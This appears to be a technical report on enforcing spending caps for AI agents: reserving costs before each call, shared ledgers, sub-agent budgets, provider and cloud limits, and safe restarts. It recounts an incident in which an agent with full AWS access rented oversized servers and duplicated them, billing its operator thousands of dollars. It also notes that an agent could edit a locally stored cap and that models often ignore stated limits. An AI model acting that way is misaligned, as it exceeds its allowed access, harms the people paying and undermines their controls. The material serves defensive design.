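In this example, input tokens cost $3 per million and output tokens cost $15 per million. The agent sends 40,000 tokens and allows a reply of up to 8,000, but the reply is only 1,000 tokens long.

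| | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved before the call | $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.24 |
| Settled after the call | $0.12 | $0.015 | $0.135 |
| Returned to the budget | $0 | $0.105 | $0.105 |

If only $0.20 is left, the harness refuses this call, even though a cost of $0.135 would have fit within the cap. It does so because a full-length reply would cost $0.24, and nobody can tell beforehand how long the reply will be.

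In outline, the procedure is:

```
call(prompt, max_output):
    quote = tokens(prompt) * input_price + max_output * output_price
    in one transaction:
        if spent + reserved + quote > cap: refuse the call
        reserved = reserved + quote
        save the call as pending
    reply = send(prompt, max_output)
    in one transaction:
        reserved = reserved - quote
        spent = spent + actual cost
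        mark the call as settled
```

The check and the reservation belong in one transaction. Otherwise, two runs can reserve the same money, as in the earlier lost-update example.

*BOSS* (2026), a method that samples several answers from a model and selects one, applies the same rule in tokens. If *C* is the number of tokens used so far, tok(*p*) the length of the prompt, *L* the output limit and *B* the budget, it makes a call only if:

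*C* + tok(*p*) + *L* ≤ *B*

The call can't use more than tok(*p*) + *L*, so a total within the budget before the call is still within it afterwards. The total starts at zero and therefore never passes *B*.

Reserving usually leaves a little money unspent. If the hourly agent made only calls like the one above, a reserving harness would allow 147 and stop at $19.845. A harness that checks spending after each call would allow 149 and stop at $20.115, or higher if the last reply were long.

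When the next call doesn't fit the remaining budget, the harness can also lower the output limit until it does. If $0.20 is left and the example prompt costs $0.12, the remaining $0.08 is enough for 5,333 output tokens. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that similarly limits each reply to the tokens left in the budget. As described, this limit covers only the reply, so a run with 10,000 tokens left would still exceed its budget if it sent a 40,000-token prompt.

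Chen and colleagues forbid lowering the reply's token limit to make a call affordable, which seems right for most agents. If the reply needs 6,000 tokens and stops at 5,333, the agent has paid $0.20 for an incomplete file or tool call. *BOSS* has an easier alternative, because it can return the most common answer it has sampled so far.

### Four stages and one equation

In the design by Chen and colleagues, every model and tool call passes through a gateway, a separate service that the agent can't bypass. The gateway handles each model call in four stages:

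1. **Reserve.** It calculates the largest number of tokens the call could use and sets them aside. It saves the reservation, along with a record of the intended call, before doing anything else.
2. **Dispatch.** It records that the call is going out, then sends it.
3. **Settle.** When it receives a verifiable usage record, it books the actual tokens as spent and returns the rest. It does this even if the call failed from the agent's point of view.
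4. **Verify and release.** It checks the result and any side effects before passing the output to the agent.

The last stage runs after the money is spent, but it keeps an unverified result from triggering further calls. The first stage's calculation must cover the complete request, including the system prompt, tool definitions and conversation so far. The gateway also adds a fixed margin for metering errors.

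At every moment, the ledger has to satisfy a conservation equation:

```
H = S_settled + P_inflight + A_node + A_ordinary + A_recovery
```

*H* is the cap for the whole run, in tokens. The table below applies the equation to an illustrative cap of one million tokens and the example call, which reserves 48,000 tokens and uses 41,000.

| Term | Tokens counted | Before the call | During the call | After settlement |
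|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_settled | Already spent | 300,000 | 300,000 | 341,000 |
| P_inflight | Reserved for calls with no confirmed cost yet | 0 | 48,000 | 0 |
| A_node | Left in the accounts of authorized subtasks | 200,000 | 152,000 | 159,000 |
| A_ordinary | Not yet assigned to a subtask | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| A_recovery | Held back for resuming interrupted work | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
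| H | Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each step moves tokens from one row to another without creating any, so the harness can also check at startup that the ledger's terms add up to *H*. If they don't, the ledger must be damaged. The equation also works in dollars, which is safer when the cap is in dollars, because a million tokens could cost from $3 to $15 at the example prices, depending on how many are output.

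If the usage record shows that a call cost more than its reservation, one of the design's assumptions has failed. The gateway then stops sending calls and ends the run.

A subtask's account needs more money than the subtask will spend. Three calls at $0.135 each cost $0.405, but the account must still hold $0.24 just before the third call, so it has to start with at least $0.51. A small budget based only on past spending won't leave enough for the last call.

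### When nobody knows whether a call went through

Suppose the harness sends the example call and the connection drops. The provider may never have received the request, or it may have generated 8,000 tokens and billed for them. If the harness releases the $0.24 reservation and tries again, the agent may pay twice while the ledger shows one payment.

While the outcome of a call is unknown, Chen and colleagues keep its reservation pending and the gateway doesn't repeat the call. Unresolved costs can also block later calls. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, releases a reservation only if it can establish that the call never started. Otherwise, it charges the full reserved amount unless it can get a better measurement. It never treats a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened.

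Both rules keep the total within the cap. Leaving the entry pending gives a more accurate total if an operator can look up the call in the provider's records. Charging the maximum suits the hourly agent better, since nobody is watching and the charge can exceed the real cost by at most $0.24. When the harness starts after a crash, it can charge the maximum for every call the ledger still lists as pending, then continue.

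Either rule can miss the cost of automatic retries, because many client libraries repeat a failed request without reporting the retry to the calling code. Zhang's runtime makes one reservation for each logical call, which may include several attempts, so its counters may not match the provider's bill. A harness that enforces a dollar cap should turn off automatic retries or make a separate reservation for every attempt.

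### How existing limits compare

Khan, who compiled the incident catalog in the previous section, also tested whether existing mechanisms would have contained such an incident. Khan recreated a case in which an agent built with the LangGraph framework kept retrying, then ran the agent 30 times with each mechanism, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a spend cap of two cents.

Three of the five existing mechanisms, those in the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps or turns. The other two, LiteLLM (a proxy that forwards calls to model providers) and a small function added to LangGraph, tracked cost but checked it after each call. All five overshot the cap in 30 of 30 runs. Khan's own library, Token Budgets, reserves the maximum cost of each call beforehand and never overshot.

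The 30 runs are weaker evidence than they appear, because Khan set the model's randomness to zero and the repetitions were nearly identical. Another 160 runs, with two models at four levels of randomness, are more convincing. In these runs, Token Budgets never exceeded the cap and never wrongly refused a call.

Khan also ran the mechanisms with three providers and a cap of $0.0054, usually ten times each. The table shows average spending as a percentage of the cap.

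| Mechanism | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 | 80% | 1,395% | No completed runs |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost check after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM, check after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation, Python version | 70% | 168% | 153% |
| Reservation, Rust version | 12% | 0% | 34% |

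The 1,395% figure in the previous section came from CrewAI's limit of five. The same limit kept spending under the cap with another model. Khan included these limits because operators use them to control costs, although their designers never meant them to cap spending in dollars.

The two after-the-fact checks would do better in practice than their figures suggest. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the extra spending came to about a third of a cent, a large share of the cap only because the cap was so small. One extra 24-cent call would put the hourly agent at most 1.2% over its $20 cap. For a single agent, an operator could also get most of the protection by setting the threshold one maximum-sized call below the real cap.

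The last two rows show that reserving first works only if the reservation really is an upper limit. The Python version made a cruder estimate than the Rust version. That estimate was sometimes too low, and the Python version overspent with two of the three models. The Rust version spent nothing with Claude Haiku 4.5 because its estimate for the first call was already above the cap, so it passed the test without the agent doing any work. In a separate test with a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates as the Rust library also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

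### Sharing a budget among sub-agents

An agent that starts sub-agents has to divide its budget among them or let them share it. Khan tested both arrangements with three sub-agents running at the same time. Each tried to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. A call cost 0.023 cents but required a reservation of 0.031 cents.

| Design | Total budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
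| Shared, no lock or reservation | 0.06 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents | 30 of 30 |
| Shared, lock and reservation | 0.06 cents | 1 | 0.023 cents | 0 of 30 |
| Split three ways | 0.06 cents | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split three ways | 0.10 cents | 3 | 0.069 cents | 0 of 30 |

The first design fails the same way as the two runs in the lost-update example, because all three sub-agents check the budget before any of them records a cost. When Khan varied the budget, the code overspent only if the three calls together cost more than the budget, so a developer who tests with a generous budget will not see the mistake.

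The second design allowed only one call because two reservations came to 0.062 cents, which exceeded the budget, although the actual cost of two calls would have fitted. Splitting the same budget allowed no calls, since no share was large enough for a single reservation. A common budget allows more calls when money is short, but separate shares keep one runaway sub-agent from spending what the others need.

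When each sub-agent has a separate share, Ye and Tan require that the shares never add up to more than the parent's budget. The parent can divide the money equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each subtask, or in response to requests, with a limit on how much a sub-agent may claim. It typically holds back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused money returns to a common pool.

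They tested this rule with a researcher, an analyzer and a reporter working in sequence on 50 topics, and found no violations. This result is limited because the rule covers only the amounts allocated to agents, not the amounts they spend. The agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 was part of the same test. If the monitor checks only after each action, several sub-agents can exceed their shares and together exceed the parent's budget.

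Zhang's runtime counts the cost of each call against the spending limits of the process that made it and every process above it. The harness has to check all of these limits before the call, because a sub-agent may have money left in its own share when the common budget above it has run out.

A small error in dividing a budget among agents can let them overspend it. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent in Sikaroudi's library, the library subtracts the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so an agent with 50,000 tokens that gave a sub-agent −10,000 ended up with 60,000. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. It also rejects an unlimited allowance for a sub-agent whose parent has a limit.

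### What Rust's ownership rules add

The shared-budget mistake is easy to make, and a lock prevents it only if the programmer remembers to use it every time. Khan's library uses the Rust programming language's ownership rules to detect the mistake before the program runs. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value, and the library defines a budget as a value that code can use only once and can't copy. Spending from a budget consumes it and produces a new, smaller one. Splitting $1 into 60 and 40 cents consumes the original dollar, so the program won't compile if a later line tries to spend that dollar.

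Khan translated the faulty sub-agent code into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. This compile-time checking is the library's main advantage over a Python counter with a lock, which enforces the same cap only if the programmer has written it correctly.

The cap is calculated and enforced by an ordinary subtraction at run time, not by the ownership rules, and it can still go wrong if the estimate is too low. The rules apply only within one process, so two copies of the agent on different machines still need a shared ledger. Code with permission to create a new budget can also bypass the old one, so the library restricts that permission to a short list of approved files.

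Few current agents could use the library without a rewrite. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalog is written in Rust, and most are in Python. For the hourly agent, a database statement that checks and reserves in one step, like the one in the section on locks, gives much the same protection with less work.

### Three assumptions about the provider

Khan shows that total spending stays within the cap under certain assumptions, three of which concern the provider: it reports usage honestly, keeps its prices stable and respects the limit on output.

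The harness relies on usage reports when it returns part of each reservation, but the reports aren't always right. Khan cites four issues in the framework Pydantic AI that involve missing or incorrect usage data. The final usage figure may also never arrive if a program cancels a streamed reply partway through.

To measure the effect, Khan simulated 1,000 sessions at each of several levels of under-reporting, with a cap of two cents and costs taken from real calls.

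| Actual use compared with reported use | Sessions over the cap | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| 2 times | 666 of 1,000 | 13.9% |
| 5 times | 1,000 of 1,000 | 137.9% |
| 10 times | 1,000 of 1,000 | 354.4% |

The ledger looks correct throughout because it contains only reported costs. When the simulated harness compared it with the provider's billing data after every three calls, the average excess under fivefold under-reporting fell from 138% to 22.9%. A harness can avoid relying on usage reports altogether by never returning any part of a reservation, but the hourly agent would then get 83 of the example calls from its $20 instead of 147. Keeping the full reservation only for canceled or unexplained calls withholds much less of the budget.

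If the provider doubles its prices and the harness still uses the old ones, a $20 cap allows up to $40 of spending. A missing price is more dangerous, because code that treats it as zero gives the agent unlimited use of that model. A harness that fails closed blocks calls to any model that isn't in its price list.

The output limit doesn't cap the cost of a call's output if the provider bills for output that the limit doesn't cover. Reasoning models generate hidden text before they answer, and the provider bills for it as output. According to Khan, this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the program's output limit may not restrict it. In the worked example, a call with 1,000 visible tokens and 20,000 hidden ones would cost $0.435, against a reservation of $0.24.

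Providers offer separate controls for this, such as a maximum number of reasoning tokens. The harness should set that maximum and add its full cost to the reservation, unless the provider documents that the ordinary output limit already includes reasoning. Without a firm limit on reasoning, no reservation is certain to be large enough. Khan therefore recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls for these models and using reservations as a second layer.

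### Larger reservations or slower calls

The harness also needs a count of the tokens it is about to send. An exact count requires the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. *BOSS* uses the tokenizer of the model it runs. Users of a commercial service often have to ask the provider for a count, which takes extra time.

Khan's default method avoids the request by counting each byte of text as a token, with a safety margin for some providers. Most tokens are several bytes long, so this usually gives far too high a figure. A prompt of 40,000 tokens might contain 160,000 bytes of English, which would raise the example reservation from $0.24 to $0.60, more than four times the actual cost of $0.135. But the estimate can also be too low. For Anthropic's models, Khan found cases with complicated tool definitions where the true count was 1.88 times the estimate, and therefore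 doubles the estimate.

| Method | Reservation compared with actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes with a safety margin (default) | About 4 to 6 times | None |
| Estimate that adapts to earlier calls | 2.11 times (median) | None |
| Exact count | About 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.94 to 1.75 seconds |

Across 5,190 calls, the default reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Reasoning models required larger reservations, from 12 to 40 times the actual cost in some of Khan's tests.

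A large reservation doesn't increase spending if the harness later returns the unused part, but it makes the harness refuse calls sooner. When Khan added the library to Rig, a Rust agent framework, and gave an agent 40 tasks with a cap of five cents, the agent completed 22 and stopped after spending 4.04 cents. The reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, or just over one cent per call, so the next one would have taken the total over the cap.

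The effect is greatest when the cap is small compared with a single call. If the hourly agent had a cap of $0.83 per run, it could make two of the example calls with reservations of $0.60 and five with reservations of $0.24, although six would fit at their actual cost. With a daily cap of $20, the same reservations would leave at most $0.60 unused.

An exact count is usually worth the wait for an agent that works unattended. Over 50 calls it adds 47 to 87 seconds, which hardly matters in an hourly run. The harness could also use the byte estimate while plenty of money remains and request exact counts only when a call no longer seems to fit. Some products now offer reservations too. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement* describes a gateway that reserves an estimated cost before each request and corrects it afterwards, though its developers warn against using this early version in production. An estimate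 of the likely cost isn't enough for a strict cap, because an unusually long reply can exceed it.

### Telling the agent and stopping the agent

Ye and Tan distinguish soft enforcement from hard enforcement. Soft enforcement means telling the model how much of its budget remains, so that it can write shorter replies or skip optional steps. The model may ignore this, and earlier research they cite found that models often exceed a stated limit when it is tight. In hard enforcement, a monitor outside the model counts what the agent has used after each action and halts the agent when it passes a limit.

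Like the loop warnings described earlier, soft enforcement can't replace a hard limit. It is useful alongside one because an agent warned that its money is running out can save its work before the harness stops it.

A monitor can keep a call from exceeding the remaining budget by calculating the call's maximum cost in advance and limiting its output. Ye and Tan consider limits on steps, calls and running time fully enforceable but cost limits only approximate, because a single call can always exceed what is left. That applies only to monitors that count the cost afterwards. In Khan's comparison with a two-cent cap, Agent Contracts made one call, refused the next before sending it, and stayed within the cap. The Rust library and a locked Python counter also stayed within it.

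Their largest experiment is mainly evidence for limits other than the token cap. One agent wrote programs for 70 problems and another reviewed them, first with a contract and then without one. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and the agents received regular updates on what remained. Without it, they had six rounds, no token limit and no updates. They used an average of 3,461 tokens with the contract, far below the cap, and 34,606 without it.

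The token cap can't have caused this reduction directly, because the reported variance is too small for any of the 70 runs under contract to have reached 50,000 tokens. The savings must have come from the lower limit on rounds, the budget updates or both, and the experiment didn't test them separately.

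## Where a spend cap is enforced and how late it sees the spending

Reserving money before each call keeps a harness within its cap, but only for calls that the harness makes. If the agent rents a server, or someone uses its stolen access key, the ledger doesn't record the charges. Operators can also set limits in the prompt, in a gateway, in the model provider's account and on the cloud bill, but the limits that cover the most spending tend to act last.

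| Where the cap is | Spending it covers | Typical delay | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whatever the harness reports to the model | One step | Whoever writes the prompt, and the model can ignore it |
| Harness | Calls that the harness makes | None, if it reserves first | Anyone who can edit its code or settings, perhaps including the agent |
| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, from any agent | None, or one call | The gateway's administrators |
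| Provider's account | All calls charged to the account, even with a stolen key | Minutes, for Google's AI services | Account or project administrators |
| Cloud bill | Servers, storage, network traffic and models rented through the cloud | 8 to 24 hours | Billing administrators |

An agent that can edit files on the harness's machine may be able to raise its own spend cap if the cap is stored there. It would need an administrator's credentials to change a cap set in a gateway or a provider's account.

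### An agent that rented its own servers

On May 9, 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practice with the technology that runs the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request. The agent's user wanted it to connect to the network and index it. The agent wrote that its instructions didn't allow it to write code in Git repositories, so it asked an administrator to do the registration. It had a week before its key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, expired. DN42's members told it to read the registration guide and closed the request.

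Indexing the network meant scanning its computers for open ports. According to Lan Tian's post, many members don't mind this, and people who run scans usually announce them first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent had full access to the operator's AWS account and chose five m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth. It added load balancers and Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand) so that it could scan at 20 gigabits per second with capacity to spare. By community estimates, a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

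The agent listed these resources in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates whatever a template describes. It then applied the template repeatedly, which produced duplicate servers, load balancers and functions. After about a day, the operator noticed several charges on their credit card and shut the agent down. An email to the DN42 mailing list about an hour later gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and included a request for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894.

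Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that the figures and the explanation come from the operator's own messages, which outsiders can't readily check. One DN42 member suspected a scam on the first day, and the request for donations is another reason for caution. It is also unclear whether the operator had set up any billing alerts, so the incident shows what can happen without an effective control, but not that a particular alert failed.

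A limit on model tokens would have missed nearly all of this spending. Writing and applying a template takes only a few model calls. At 13.5 cents each, the price of the example call in the previous section, 20 calls cost $2.70, so an agent with a strict $20 cap on token spending could still have rented every server. Halting the agent would not have ended the charges either, because rented servers keep running until someone shuts them down. A harness that lets an agent rent servers therefore needs a list of the resources the agent has created and a way to shut them down.

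DN42 banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people can take part. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed."

### A stolen key and a $14,000 day

InfoQ also recounts a case that Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, described on LinkedIn. A three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in a single day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to call Claude models through Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out models from several companies. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that used Haiku, a small Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, and AWS no longer kept models off until a customer enabled them.

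No cap in the chatbot's code could have stopped this, because the attackers called Bedrock directly. A cap at a gateway would have failed too, unless the keys worked only through the gateway. A limit in the cloud account covers spending on stolen keys if it acts in time.

### Spending rate times delay

AWS Budgets sends an alert when spending passes a threshold and can also remove the permission to create more resources. Both actions depend on billing data that may be many hours old. According to AWS documentation quoted by Kelly, the tool's figures update up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. InfoQ reports that the underlying data can be delayed by up to 24 hours.

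Whatever the agent spends during the delay comes on top of the cap:

*exposure* = *spending rate* × *delay*

The table applies this to three delays. The shortest is in Google's AI Studio, where billing data can lag by ten minutes, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Google Gemini API Now Has Spend Caps*, which cites Google's documentation.

| Case | Average rate | 10 minutes | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
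| Hourly agent stuck in a loop, making a 13.5-cent call every 5 seconds | $97 an hour | $16 | $1,166 | $2,333 |
| DN42 agent | $272 an hour | $45 | $3,266 | $6,531 |
| Stolen Bedrock keys | $583 an hour | $97 | $7,000 | $14,000 |

The rates for the two real cases assume the spending was spread evenly over 24 hours, which it probably wasn't. If the attackers spent the $14,000 in six hours, the rate was $2,333 an hour, and even a ten-minute delay would have cost $389.

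A daily cap doesn't work with day-old data. If the hourly agent passes its $20 limit at 3 a.m., the billing data may not show this until the next day, when the agent has a new $20 to spend. A monthly cap will eventually trigger, but by then the agent may have spent thousands of dollars over the limit.

An operator can compensate for a short delay by setting the threshold below the real limit. With a ten-minute delay, holding the looping agent to $20 requires a threshold of $3.80. With a 12-hour delay, no threshold is low enough, because the agent spends far more than $20 before the first update arrives.

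AWS's activity log records a request to start a server or call a model within minutes, as InfoQ notes, but the cost can take up to a day to appear in billing data. An alert based on the log could have reached the DN42 operator before most of the charges built up. But at $272 an hour, an operator who sleeps through the alert for eight hours pays another $2,177, so the alert should also trigger an automatic response, such as disabling the agent's key.

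### Counting by key or by run

A gateway can count each model call as it passes through, so it doesn't have to wait for billing data. Its main weakness is that most gateways add up spending by key, user, team or project rather than by agent run, and a run may involve several keys, several providers and sub-agents on other machines.

Microsoft built a system called TokenOps to enforce one budget across a whole run. Its own comparison lists three gateways, LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare AI Gateway, that can block calls while a run is in progress. Microsoft therefore overstates its case when it argues that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway agent because the cap acts on a total known only after the run has finished.

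The better argument against relying on a monthly cap is that one run can use up the budget all the agents share. Suppose the hourly agent has a cap of $600 a month instead of $20 a day. If it spends $20 on the first day and gets stuck on the second, it can spend another $580 before the cap stops it. That leaves nothing for the rest of the month for any agent on the same key.

TokenOps attaches a run ID to every call, wherever it comes from, and a wrapper around the model client checks the run's budget before sending each call. At about 80% of the budget, the system switches to a cheaper model or tells the agent to answer with what it has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, the system shortens the permitted reply or halts the run. After a halt, it refuses every later call in that run until an operator resumes it. These decisions follow fixed rules and don't use a model.

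In the first version, a research agent and a summarizing agent ran as separate processes, and each kept its own count of spending, starting from zero. A run with a $2 cap could therefore spend $2 on research and another $2 on the summary, and every test still passed. Microsoft fixed the bug by moving the count into a shared ledger.

By default, TokenOps reads a local copy of the shared ledger before each call and updates the ledger afterwards. This avoids a network round trip, but agents working at the same time can act on an outdated total. With a stricter setting, TokenOps reads the shared ledger itself before every call.

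In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The baseline had no controls, so the trials don't show how much TokenOps improves on an ordinary gateway with a sensible cap. TokenOps also wouldn't have stopped the DN42 agent from renting servers, because the TokenOps ledger counts the cost of model calls, not server rental.

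### What providers enforce

On March 16, 2026, Google introduced monthly spend caps for each project in AI Studio, its service for developers who use Gemini models. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) reports that a billing error seven months earlier had left some developers with bills above $70,000 for services they never used. Competitors such as OpenAI had already introduced hard limits.

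In July, Google added spend caps to its wider cloud platform as a public preview. According to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026), the caps take effect within minutes for AI services, while ordinary billing data can take hours. The caps are faster because Google estimates costs from list prices, so a customer with a discount may reach the cap before spending that much.

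The caps still allow some overspending. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that calls in progress are allowed to finish and that customers pay for any usage before the cap takes effect. It recommends setting the cap slightly below the real limit. Each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month, and only four services qualify: the Gemini API, Google's agent platform, and two services for running code, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Ordinary virtual servers aren't covered, so an agent that rented large servers from Google could still run up a bill like the one in the DN42 case.

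Anyone with permission to configure spend caps for the project or its billing account can lift a cap. Once someone lifts a cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless someone raises its amount. Moving the project to another billing account also removes the cap. An agent's credentials therefore shouldn't give it permission to configure caps or any control over billing.

Google's own accounts differ on how long a block lasts. Nambi describes a block that stays until somebody lifts it, but according to the more detailed documentation, Google lifts it automatically at the start of the next month. An agent still stuck in its loop would then start spending again. An operator who wants the stop to last until a person clears it needs a separate halt record.

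AWS has been slower to offer a cap that acts before the money is spent. The AWS re:Post community guide *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* warns that alerts alone don't stop spending and advises users to pair each budget with a separate means of enforcement. On December 1, 2026, AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, which gives each user, group or application a dollar budget. The gateway enforces the budget "before a request ever gets to the model", AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in a speech quoted in Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*.

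Bedrock Gateway is in gated preview, according to CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026), and many customers therefore can't rely on it yet. Like other gateways, it would protect against a stolen key only if that key couldn't also call Bedrock directly.

AWS already had a strict spending cap for quantum computers. Under the limits described in *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025), AWS checks each task before creating it and rejects any that would exceed the remaining budget. Such a cap is easier to enforce for a quantum task, which is a single purchase, than for a server, whose final cost depends on how long it runs.

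The harness enforces the dollar cap in Anthropic's Agent SDK, so the cap limits a run made with that software but not other uses of the same key. If a provider sells credit in advance, a small balance with automatic top-ups switched off can cap spending on the whole account. An operator should test any provider's budget setting with a small amount before relying on it, because some only send an email.

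### Limiting what the agent can buy

A limit on purchases needs no billing data, because the cloud service checks each request. The two main kinds on AWS are service control policies, which set the most that anyone in an account is allowed to do, and service quotas, which limit how much of a resource the account can have. Schmidt recommends using the policies to block expensive types of server. InfoQ adds that each agent should have its own account, so that strict rules for the agent don't affect anything else.

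If an account can run at most *n* servers, and the most expensive permitted type costs *p* dollars an hour, then the servers can't cost more than this per day:

24 × *n* × *p*

Two servers at an illustrative 5 cents an hour cost $2.40 a day, however many times the agent applies its template. The policy needs to limit both the type and the number of servers. If it limits only the type, an agent that creates 100 small servers spends $120 a day. If it limits only the number, the agent can choose the largest servers available. Network traffic, storage and load balancers have their own prices and need their own limits.

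Restricting an agent to cheap models helps less, because it lowers the price of each call without limiting the number of calls. InfoQ argues that existing controls would have blocked the requests in both incidents, which is plausible for the large servers and the more expensive Claude models. But if the stolen keys had worked only for Haiku, the attackers could have kept calling it. If Haiku cost a fifth as much as the models they used, the same number of tokens would still have cost $2,800.

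A rate limit closes this gap by capping the spending rate in the exposure formula. At 100,000 tokens a minute and $1 per million tokens, nobody can spend more than $144 a day, even with a stolen key. The limit has to be set on the account with the provider, because an attacker can bypass one in the harness.

As Kelly points out, these limits don't track what a run has already spent, so they complement a spend cap rather than replace it. An account limited to $2.40 a day can still waste $72 in a month. For the hourly agent, a sensible arrangement would be a key that works with only one model at a limited rate and can't create servers, while the harness enforces the $20 cap.

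### Knight Capital's unconnected limits

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes an older and much more expensive example of a limit that couldn't stop the spending. On August 1, 2012, an automated stock-trading system at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

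The error began when a technician copied new trading code to seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, and on the eighth server it still did. Power Peg was meant to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares, and nobody had tested Power Peg since. The server therefore kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

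Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. By the end, the firm had unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and short sales of about $3.15 billion, together more than 3,000 times the limit. On average, its positions grew by $2 million in less than a second.

Knight relied on staff to stop the orders, using a monitoring tool that showed positions only after the trades had gone through. The tool sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and its reports became inaccurate. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly find the cause, because the account combined trades from several sources. A run ID solves this problem for agents by showing which run did the spending.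 Another system had sent 97 emails mentioning the Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but this let incoming orders activate Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

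One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profit and loss. Elsewhere at Knight, position limits didn't count outstanding orders. An agent's ledger would have a similar flaw if it left out calls in progress.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The rule Knight had broken requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders from exceeding set financial limits. To comply, a broker must check the limit before an order reaches the market, much as a reserving harness checks the budget before it sends a call.

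## Restarting safely after a stop

Any of the stops described so far can interrupt an action. Suppose the hourly agent's harness sends a bank a request to pay a supplier $500, and the process stops before it saves the reply. The next run finds a payment with no recorded result. If the request never arrived, the supplier is still waiting for the money. If the bank has already paid, sending the request again costs another $500.

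Even with careful file handling, a restarted harness may be unable to determine whether an action took effect. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that logs every action before carrying it out. That harness can still crash after an action has taken effect but before it has saved the result. Programmers also tend to forget that the request may still be on its way, so the bank may pay a minute after the harness has checked and found no payment.

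### Recording the intention and attaching a key

Before sending a request, the harness should write it in full to disk with the status "sending", then change the status to "done" when the reply arrives. After a crash, a request with no record was never sent and one marked "done" needs no repeat, so only those marked "sending" are in doubt. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists logging side effects before they run among the ten decisions a builder should settle first.

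Databases have long worked this way, but their logs also contain what they need to undo or redo a change. *LogAct* (2026) points out that an agent's action can be arbitrary code, so the log records what the agent attempted but provides no general way to reverse it.

An idempotency key makes it safe to resend the request. The harness attaches this unique value, usually random, so that the service can recognize a repeat. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves the first result for each key and returns it for every later request with that key, unless the request's details have changed, in which case it returns an error. The harness therefore has to save the key and the exact request in the intention record and resend both unchanged. If the first attempt ended in a server error, Stripe returns that error again, so the harness still has to find out what happened.

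Keys also expire. Stripe may delete them once they are 24 hours old, and it then treats a repeated request as new. Chargebee, a billing service, recognizes them for only 30 minutes. If the hourly agent crashes at 9:10, its next run starts 50 minutes later, and Chargebee could bill the customer twice. A weekend halt can outlast a Stripe key too, so the intention record needs to include the key's expiry time.

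The harness should create the key because models handle keys inconsistently. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models reused the valid key every time.

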